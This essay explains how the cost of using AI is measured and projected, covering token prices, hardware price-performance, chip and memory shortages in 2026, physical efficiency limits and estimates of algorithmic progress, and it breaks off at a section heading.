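# Forecasting how fast AI gets cheaper, and testing rival forecasts

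## What it means for AI to get cheaper

The price of using AI has fallen steeply since late 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3, a large language model (a system that reads and writes text), to the public. GPT-3 then cost $60 per million tokens, the pieces of text by which sellers bill. Three years later, a model that did equally well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, cost $0.06, according to Appenzeller (2024) in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure the fall more carefully and to project it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that such projections bear on when AI will compete with human labour on cost and how widely available the best systems will be.

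Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold a year to several hundredfold. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about data, but much of it comes from people using "cost" to mean at least five different quantities.

### Basic terms

In training, computers adjust a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The developer pays for this once per model. Inference is running the finished model, and somebody pays for it each time the model is used. Both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

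A token is usually part of a word, and an English word is one or two tokens. Most sellers charge more per token for what the model writes than for what the customer sends. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so using them can be expensive even at a low price per token.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, which recurs in this literature, is a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so any provider can run it and compete on price. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model often has much of the larger one's ability and costs a fraction as much to run.

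### Five quantities called the cost of AI

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys on given hardware. It improves as chip makers pack in more transistors, design chips specifically for AI, and support lower-precision number formats, which use fewer bits for each number. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an older estimate that the price-performance of graphics processors used for machine learning doubled about every two years, and that lower precision improved it by up to another factor of ten.

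Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better methods and, in most estimates, better data. Researchers often combine this gain with growth in the amount of computation used, in a measure called effective compute. A developer with ten times the FLOP of some base year and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Training computation is counted in operations, not money, so a fall in it does not by itself determine what customers pay.

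Price per token is the figure on a seller's price list. It is easy to look up but also easy to misread, because tokens from strong and weak models are different goods. Appenzeller, in the same article that reports the thousandfold fall, notes that OpenAI's leading model of late 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-3 at launch. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted prices of individual models fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. A hedonic index, which uses regression to hold quality constant, fell about 40% a year over the same months. Sellers mostly leave an old model's price unchanged and release a better model at a similar price.

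The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score or completes a given task. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. A version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

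Finally, frontier cost is the cost of running the most capable models at their best settings, whatever score they reach. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's run of o3 at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark.

The price of a fixed level of performance can fall while the cost at the frontier rises. Suppose, for example, that only model A is on sale in the first year, and that B and C arrive in the second.

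| Year | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60% | $20 | 50,000 | $1.00 |
| 2 | B | 60% | $5 | 20,000 | $0.10 |
| 2 | C | 80% | $10 | 500,000 | $5.00 |

A buyer who needs a score of only 60% now pays a tenth of the year-one price, while one who insists on the best model pays five times as much as in year one, even though the best model's price per token has halved. The second buyer is not being overcharged relative to year one, because no model on sale then scored 80%.

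METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats each model as a function *s*(*x*) that gives the score obtained by spending *x*. The inverse function gives the spending a model needs to reach a chosen score. The fixed-performance price is the lowest such spending across all models on sale, tracked over time at one score. Frontier cost is the amount *x* that a user spends on the best model.

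Both movements show up in real prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Cottier (2025) concludes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testing a new capability thoroughly is expensive when it first appears, but that a great many people can afford to use it soon afterwards.

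### What goes into the price of a task

The price of a task is a product of four factors:

> price per task = price per FLOP × FLOP per token × tokens per task × the seller's markup

The units cancel to leave dollars per task. "Price per FLOP" here means what the computation costs the seller, and the markup is the ratio of the selling price to that cost. A seller who loses money on each sale has a markup below one.

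As an invented example, suppose $2 buys a billion billion FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters in use needs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 200 billion FLOP per token, so a million tokens cost the seller 40 cents. A task that takes 5,000 tokens then costs a fifth of a cent to serve, and with a markup of 2.5 the customer pays half a cent. Suppose that over the next year computation gets 1.35 times cheaper, better methods cut the FLOP per token by a factor of 3, and competition lowers the markup from 2.5 to 2. Together, these changes would make the task about five times cheaper for the customer. But if the new model also uses twice as many tokens for the task, the price falls only about 2.5-fold.

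Appenzeller's list of causes fits this scheme well. Better chips, and the move from 16-bit towards 4-bit arithmetic, lower the price per FLOP. Smaller models lower the FLOP per token. By late 2024, a model with one billion parameters could beat a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. Open-weight models reduce the markup. The list leaves out tokens per task, which matters more now than it did then, when reasoning models were only just arriving. An Epoch AI essay on inference costs argues that harder tasks often inherently take more steps, so the number of tokens per task tends to rise at the frontier.

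Researchers rarely measure the factors separately. A posted token price combines the price per FLOP, the FLOP per token and the markup. Appenzeller tracked this price at a fixed score, as did Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, who found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. Neither series counts the tokens a task takes, so a new model with a low token price would look cheap even if it needed ten times as many tokens. Zhu's main index has the same limit. Zhu's second set of indices multiplies price by output tokens, but the token counts were measured once, in mid-2026, and applied to earlier months, so these indices also miss changes in a given model's token use. Gundlach and colleagues multiply token prices by the tokens each model used on the benchmark, which captures all four factors. Roodman and Bye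 also use the price per completed question. Studies of hardware prices isolate the price per FLOP. Studies of training efficiency measure none of the four factors directly, although the methods they track often lower the FLOP per token.

Gundlach and colleagues partly separate these factors by assuming that the prices of open-weight models include little markup, since any provider can host them. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, they find that the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year overall and 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. The ratio of the two, about 1.15, is a rough measure of shrinking markups. I would not rely on it, because the same ratio on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, is 2.5. Dividing 4.6 by a hardware trend of 1.43 leaves 3.2, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes both FLOP per token and tokens per task.

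The identity has weaknesses too. A FLOP is an imperfect unit for inference, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists an analysis from November 2026 in which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain computing capacity. The markup is also hard to determine. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the measured fall may be subsidy. Another reader pointed out that real work also needs retries, checking and human sign-off, which the model's bill doesn't include.

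### Converting between rates

Authors report the same kind of trend as a yearly factor, a percentage fall, a halving time or a number of log points. A log point is a change of one in the natural logarithm, equal to a factor of about 2.72. If a price falls by a factor *f* each year, then:

> log points per year, *g* = ln *f*
>
> percentage fall per year = 1 − 1/*f*
>
> halving time in years = 0.693 / *g*
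>
> years to a *K*-fold fall = ln *K* / *g*

Log points are the most convenient of these because they can be added to combine the effects of several factors. In the invented example above, hardware contributed 0.30 log points to the fall, methods 1.10 and the markup 0.22, while extra tokens offset 0.69. The total is 0.93 log points, which equals the same 2.5-fold fall.

Percentages cause the most confusion. A price that falls 47% a quarter, the average in Roodman and Bye, is at 53% of its starting level after one quarter and about 8% after four, a 13-fold fall. "Thirty per cent a year" is also ambiguous, because the factor is 1.43 if costs fall by 30% but 1.30 if performance per dollar rises by 30%. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.43 but cite a source titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies 1.30. Using 1.30 would raise their algorithmic figure for GPQA Diamond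 from 3.2 to 3.5, a small difference that compounds over time.

Total price declines can be compared only if we know how long each took. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes Stanford's AI Index for a 280-fold fall in the token price of GPT-3.5-level performance over 23 months. That is a fall of about 19-fold per year, faster than the 10-fold per year implied by Appenzeller's thousandfold fall over three years.

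Conversion can also show that two figures from the same source disagree. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a roughly 600-fold decline in token prices over 2020–2026 and a halving time of 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models. At that pace, a 600-fold decline would take a little over nine halvings, or about ten years. Presumably the 600-fold figure compares expensive early models with cheap recent ones, while the halving time follows prices within a tier.

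The table below applies the formulas to five rates that later sections examine.

| What is falling | Yearly factor | Log points a year | Halving time | Years to a thousandfold fall | Years to a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation on AI hardware | 1.35 | 0.30 | 2.3 years | 23 | 46 |
| Quality-adjusted list price per token (Zhu) | 1.67 | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 13.5 | 27 |
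| Computation for a given task, from better algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Token price at a fixed exam score (Appenzeller) | 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 3 | 6 |
| Price per question at a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 2.56 | 3.2 months | 2.7 | 5.4 |

A millionfold fall takes twice as long as a thousandfold one, since a million is a thousand squared. Starting from late 2026, a millionfold fall would take until early 2032 at the fastest of these rates and until around 2072 at the slowest. The uncertainty within a single estimate can matter nearly as much as the choice of estimate. Zhu's 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89 log points a year, which puts a thousandfold fall between 8 and 63 years away.

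All these dates assume a constant rate, which may not hold. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic gives a fourfold gain, but only once. Competition can shrink markups only until prices approach sellers' costs. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached performance level falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Zhu's main index shows no clear fall between January and July 2026. A forecaster therefore has to decide which rate describes the quantity they are forecasting, and whether that rate will last long enough to produce a thousandfold fall, let alone a millionfold one.

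## Projecting the price of computing hardware

The price per FLOP has a longer record than any other factor in the price of a task. Forecasters usually divide each chip's speed by its price, plot the result against the year, and extend the line. The slope depends on how they define speed and price.

### Building the series

A chip's price can mean what a buyer pays to own it or what a customer pays to rent it by the hour. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses launch prices of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computation, and leaves out rivals such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, in a newer series, includes TPUs and weights each chip by its sales:

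> performance per dollar in a quarter = total peak performance of the chips sold ÷ total dollars spent on them

This tracks what people bought, so a shift in spending towards a cheaper kind of chip raises the figure even if no chip has improved. Correcting for inflation matters less, since the series grows 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars.

Neither series covers electricity, idle time or how long a chip lasts. A fuller calculation is:

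> cost per FLOP = (purchase price + lifetime electricity) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use)

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, at $30,000, with a power draw of 700 watts and a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its electricity costs about $3,000 over five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip runs at an assumed 40% of peak for all five years, a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a three-year life, a dollar buys 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

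A dollar buys much less computation when spent on renting hardware than on purchasing it. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 an hour and 40% of peak performance, a dollar buys 0.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rent also covers servers, networking, buildings, idle hours and profit. A series that switches from purchase prices to rents halfway through would show a large jump that never happened. Even switching from transaction rents to advertised ones would cancel about a year of progress.

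The share of peak speed that a chip achieves is the hardest term to estimate, because the chip is often idle while data arrives from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and writes text for a single user. The chip must read all 100 gigabytes for every token. If it can read 4 trillion bytes a second, it writes 40 tokens a second and does about 8 trillion operations a second, under 1% of the H100's peak. Sellers avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters helps produce tokens for all of them. But a new chip with twice the peak speed and the same memory bandwidth may be of little benefit to such a seller.

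### How the number format changes the answer

Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4. Halving the bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. On that measure, the GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of the older H100 at the end of 2025.

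The table below converts that ratio back into plain operations, using the H100's 2025 price of $26,000 and assuming that each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed of both chips. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it runs 4-bit models at its 8-bit speed.

| Format the model needs | H100, billion FLOP/s per dollar | GB200, billion FLOP/s per dollar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 38 | 67 | 1.76-fold |
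| 8-bit | 76 | 134 | 1.76-fold |
| 4-bit | 76 | 268 | 3.5-fold |

A buyer who used 16-bit numbers on the H100 and moves to 4-bit numbers on the GB200 gains sevenfold. The whole gain is real if the buyer's model tolerates the 4-bit format, but a factor of four comes from the change of format and shouldn't be projected as a trend. It is safer to project only the other factor, 1.76, and add any remaining format gain once.

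The GB200's advantage over the H100 in Epoch AI's measure also depends on the date of the H100 price. It is 2.2-fold instead of 1.76-fold when the H100 is taken at its 2023 price in constant dollars.

### Estimates of the trend

The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computation back to calculation by hand and found that it began falling much faster around the Second World War. His history shows that the decline can continue through several changes of technology, from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors. It is less useful for predicting how fast the cost will fall with today's AI chips.

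The usual starting point for GPUs is a 2022 analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for Epoch AI. They found that FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (a factor of 1.33 a year) across 470 GPU models released from 2006 to 2021. For the GPUs used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years (a factor of 1.40 a year). In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, Rahman (2024) estimated a factor of about 1.3 a year for AI hardware.

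Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year covers chips bought from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. That is faster than the older figures, but three years is a short period and the growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The estimate also depends on the fitting method, since the first and last values alone, 5.6 × 10¹¹ and 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, imply growth of about 40% a year.

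A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also a factor of about 1.49 a year over nine years. Part of that improvement was a one-time gain from adding tensor cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, which the P100 lacked.

The choice between these rates matters less than it seems when forecasting what customers will pay. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.43, and at that rate hardware accounts for about a fifth, in log points, of the price decline they measured on GPQA Diamond. At 1.49, it would account for about a quarter.

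### Shortages of chips and memory in late 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and holds each chip's price constant, except for the H100 and H200, so it misses a sharp rise in prices during 2026. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100, according to data from the price tracker Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. GPU servers also became more expensive to buy, by 20–30% or more according to a source cited in Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and some of the increases were demanded months after customers had signed contracts.

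The price of computation on a chip is its rent divided by its speed, so it rises with demand for the chip even when the chip performs as well as before. Manufacturers need years to add factory capacity, so when demand jumps, customers bid against each other for a nearly fixed supply, and those who cannot get new chips turn to old ones. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes a 22% rise in H100 rents in a single month to this spillover. Computation can also cost more on a better chip. If a new chip is twice as fast but rents for two and a half times as much, computation on it costs 25% more.

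Memory has made the shortage worse. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and their servers need ordinary working memory (DRAM). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce's forecasts for the four quarters of 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to a further rise of 8–31%.

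TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that memory, including flash storage, will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by half from 2026 to 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall about 9% in 2027. Anyone who infers growth in computing power from growth in total spending would badly overestimate it in such a year.

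Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce instead expects the industry's output to grow noticeably from 2026 to 2028. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling in early 2028 in its base case, and in late 2027 if demand is weak.

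Chip rents may already have peaked. Renting Nvidia's B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. New American export rules had left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports a claim by one unnamed executive at a supplier that multi-year rents for some advanced chips dropped 30–40% within weeks. If the claim is right, it matters more than the daily rates, because multi-year rents reflect what both sides expect later prices to be. Several public indexes stayed fairly stable, as World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* notes, though most of their data come from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The indexes include little data from the largest cloud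 companies, which account for most demand.

A forecaster can handle a shortage by separating the trend from a temporary premium:

> log price per FLOP = starting level − trend × years + shortage premium

The B300's rental price rose 58% in a year, or 0.46 log points. If the whole rise is a premium that halves each year, and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year (0.34 log points), computation would get 43% cheaper over the next year, compared with 29% if the premium persisted. Over ten years, the premium has much less effect on the average yearly fall. The price would fall about 46-fold in total instead of 29-fold, entirely because the starting price was unusually high.

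It is a mistake to fit a new price trend to a year of shortage. Extrapolating B300 rents from such a year would predict that computation gets more expensive indefinitely, and extrapolating from the rebound would predict a collapse. Higher rents also don't necessarily raise prices for customers. H100 rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, according to Axios figures in ot.gr's *AI* (2026), which attributed the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

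### Physical limits

Shortages end, but the chips themselves cannot improve forever. Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch by moving electric charge and lose almost all of its energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient such chips could become by adding up the two main uses of energy:

> energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches per FLOP) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

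Each term has a lower limit. A transistor must use enough energy per switch to keep random heat from flipping it. Wires get shorter only if transistors shrink, and in an industry roadmap's projection, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, although physics would permit much smaller transistors. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts saves a lot of energy, but below about 0.1 volts a transistor's on and off states become too similar for practical circuits.

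Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and computed the energy. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for number format. One standard deviation either way runs from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. GPU efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 21 years, and a 40-fold gain about 14.

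Memory could bring the practical limit closer. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses roughly 500 times as much energy as computing with it once. Chips reduce this energy use by reusing each number many times, but the estimate of the limit mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it omits most of the energy used to fetch data from memory.

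Electricity also limits how far prices can fall, well before chips reach the physical limit. An H100 and its power cost $33,000 over five years. A thousandfold fall would bring the cost of the same work to $33, but the electricity alone costs $3,000 today, so energy efficiency would have to rise about 90-fold even if the chips were free. Ten years at the historical pace would raise it 13-fold, which limits the total fall to about 140-fold. Starting from a rental price of $2.74 an hour, the limit is about 500-fold, reached only if the owner charges just for electricity. Both limits assume flat electricity prices and an unchanged number format.

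One common reply to these limits is that specialised chips have less overhead. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. But the TPU's price there is what Google pays its manufacturers, while the H100's includes Nvidia's large margin, so much of the gap may be Nvidia's profit. Ho and colleagues also already allow for chips with far less overhead than the H100, so specialisation helps designers approach the limit but doesn't raise it.

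A stronger reply is that chips can use lower precision, since the energy for a multiplication falls roughly with the square of the number of bits. If a 4-bit operation counts as equal to a 16-bit one, the headroom rises from 207-fold to about 3,300-fold. But this gain comes only once, and only for models that still work well at 4 bits.

New devices could exceed the limit. Ho and colleagues exclude analog and optical computing, chips that compute inside the memory, and reversible logic, which recovers energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Their estimate therefore gives no reason to think such devices are impossible. Time is the bigger obstacle for a ten-year forecast, because a new device would have to go from development to mass production and then replace a large share of existing chips. It seems reasonable to give this a small probability and leave it out of the central forecast.

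### What hardware could supply in ten years

The table extends each trend for ten years.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Fall in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, AI hardware | 1.30 | 14-fold |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs | 1.33 | 17-fold |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, machine-learning GPUs | 1.40 | 29-fold |
| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.49 (1.36 to 1.66) | 54-fold (22 to 160) |

A 30-fold fall in the price of computing hardware over ten years is a sensible central estimate, and 15- to 50-fold is a plausible range. On a log scale, 30-fold is half of a thousandfold fall. A move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could double the fall, and the end of the 2026 shortage could multiply it by about 1.6 for someone who starts from that year's rental prices. Together, these would bring the central estimate to less than a hundredfold. For hardware alone to produce a thousandfold fall, performance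 per dollar would have to double every year for ten years, as it did for about 18 months when Blackwell chips arrived. If hardware follows the trends in the table instead, the other factors in the price of a task would have to contribute a further 20- to 70-fold to reach a thousandfold fall.

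## Estimating how fast better algorithms save computation

Better training methods could supply the remaining 20- to 70-fold reduction over ten years by cutting computation only 1.35- to 1.53-fold a year, if the whole saving were passed on in the price of a task. Nearly all estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. They range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers disagree about which savings to count and hold different things fixed.

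### Comparing models at a fixed score

The simpler of the two main methods measures how little computation later models need to match a past model's score. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. They trained later networks from scratch to that accuracy and counted the FLOP each used. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, so the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

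The method needs almost no theory, but its result depends on how wasteful the starting model was. AlexNet's developers ran through their training images about 90 times. If they had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have found only a 30-fold saving, even though every later network would have been just as good. The method also works better when later models only just reach the old score, but most developers aim higher.

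### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method uses models of many sizes and dates, and lets a regression separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training data, and researchers call this relationship a scaling law. Ho and colleagues added the date to it:

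> loss = *A* · e^(−*at*) / *N*^α + *B* · e^(−*bt*) / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *t* is the number of years since a base year. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its data grow. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly it falls each year when neither grows. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so the savings on parameters and on data multiply, and in log points they add:

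> yearly saving in log points, *g* = *a*/α + *b*/β

Suppose both exponents are 0.10, *a* is 0.04 and *b* is 0.06. Better methods then shrink the first term by about 4% a year. A developer without them would need a model 1.49 times as large to get the same improvement, because 1.49 to the power 0.10 is 1.04. Matching the improvement in the second term would take 1.82 times as much data. The larger model and extra data together require 2.7 times the computation, so *g* is 1.0 and the computation needed halves every 8.3 months. If the exponents were 0.08 instead, the same yearly improvements in loss would imply a 3.5-fold saving, so a small error in the exponents causes a large error in the estimate.

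On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is equivalent to a 2.7-fold saving each year (1.8 to 6.3). Their estimates imply a total saving of about 22,000-fold when extrapolated over 2014–2023, but they warned that no two models in their data show a gain close to that large.

The main difficulty is that the largest models tend to be the newest, which makes it hard for the regression to separate the effect of size from the effect of date. Ho and colleagues also fitted versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version. The data therefore can't show whether methods got steadily better at every scale or mainly for large models.

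These savings are in training and only partly carry over to inference, so a price forecast can't use the training figure directly. They carry over because a smaller model needs proportionally fewer FLOP per token. If a sixfold training saving came equally from parameters and data, the model would shrink by the square root of six, and computation per token would fall by a factor of about 2.4. A 20-fold saving would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. The effect could be smaller, because Ho and colleagues attribute several times as much of the past improvement to better use of data as to better use of parameters. It could also be larger, because developers can train a small model for longer.

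### Replacing loss with a capability score

Few customers pay for low loss on Wikipedia articles, which made up much of that test data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark results instead. They took 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the fit could place every model on one scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training computation:

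> capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *q*

The slope *k* is the capability a developer gains when the natural log of computation rises by one, and *q* is the quality of the methods. If *q* rises by Δ*q* in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*q*/*k*).

The estimate of *k* comes from models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Calculating *q* for other models with this value shows that *q* rose 0.297 a year among record-setting models, excluding distilled ones. Better algorithms therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

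The estimate of *k* is uncertain because it comes from only twelve models. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 family alone gives a saving of about fourfold, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. A lower *k* raises the estimated saving in two ways, because it attributes more of the improvement to better methods and makes each unit of *q* equivalent to more computation. Across the three families, the estimates and their intervals range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Estimating *k* from every model with known training computation uses a larger sample and gives a saving of only 2.7-fold, but it wrongly attributes some of the gain from newer methods to computation.

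As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also applies the fixed-score method within narrow bands of capability. The estimated yearly savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Ho and colleagues consider this method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold saving every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

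### Catch-up and frontier progress

Grok 4 and GPT-5 also illustrate the difference between two things people want to measure, catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model a developer could train with a given amount of computation.

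Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training computation. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well old methods would have performed at today's scale. Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from small models.

Catch-up is probably also faster than frontier progress. Developers who reach a performance level after the first already know that it is possible, may know roughly how to reach it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Catch-up is the relevant kind of progress for forecasting the fixed-performance price. Frontier progress matters more for the cost of reaching a level that no model has reached yet.

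The highest recent estimate is for catch-up and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each threshold score (5, 10, 15 and so on), they took the first model to pass it and each later model that passed it with less computation than any before. A line fitted through those models gives a yearly saving for that threshold.

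The savings rise with the threshold, from about 9-fold a year at a score of 20 to 26-fold at 35 and 30,000-fold at 45. An average of the slopes, weighted by judgement, gives about 60-fold, while the median gives 16-fold. Much of that gap comes from the threshold of 45, whose line covers less than seven months of 2025. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. MIRI gives the researcher's overall expectation for the next year as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

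One reader of the post objected that the result depended mostly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models easy to match with less computation. The reader suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

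The researcher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Several thresholds that neither model affects also showed savings of 16- to 26-fold. The reader then withdrew the claim about the two models and agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up, but still thought the method overestimated the rate. The researcher and the reader ended up with similar forecasts for savings over the following year, about 13-fold and 20-fold.

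The rerun answers the objection about those two models, but other problems remain. The method always picks the model with the least computation, so any model whose computation Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis gave an estimate of about 200-fold because of a couple of such errors. The data also leave out many models whose developers don't disclose enough for an estimate. OpenAI's o1, for instance, plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation. If so, the line for that level starts too high. Missing models later in the period would bias the result the other way.

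Reasoning models cause a different problem because they reach higher scores partly by writing more tokens for each question, which moves computation from training to use. The researcher counts this as genuine algorithmic progress and argues that the cost of running a model is usually small compared with what it makes possible. That may be reasonable for judging whether a dangerous capability will spread, but it doesn't help forecast the price of a task. In the post's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training computation. Yet the newer model cost more to use, because it had a similar price per token and wrote many more tokens.

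### Gains that grow with scale

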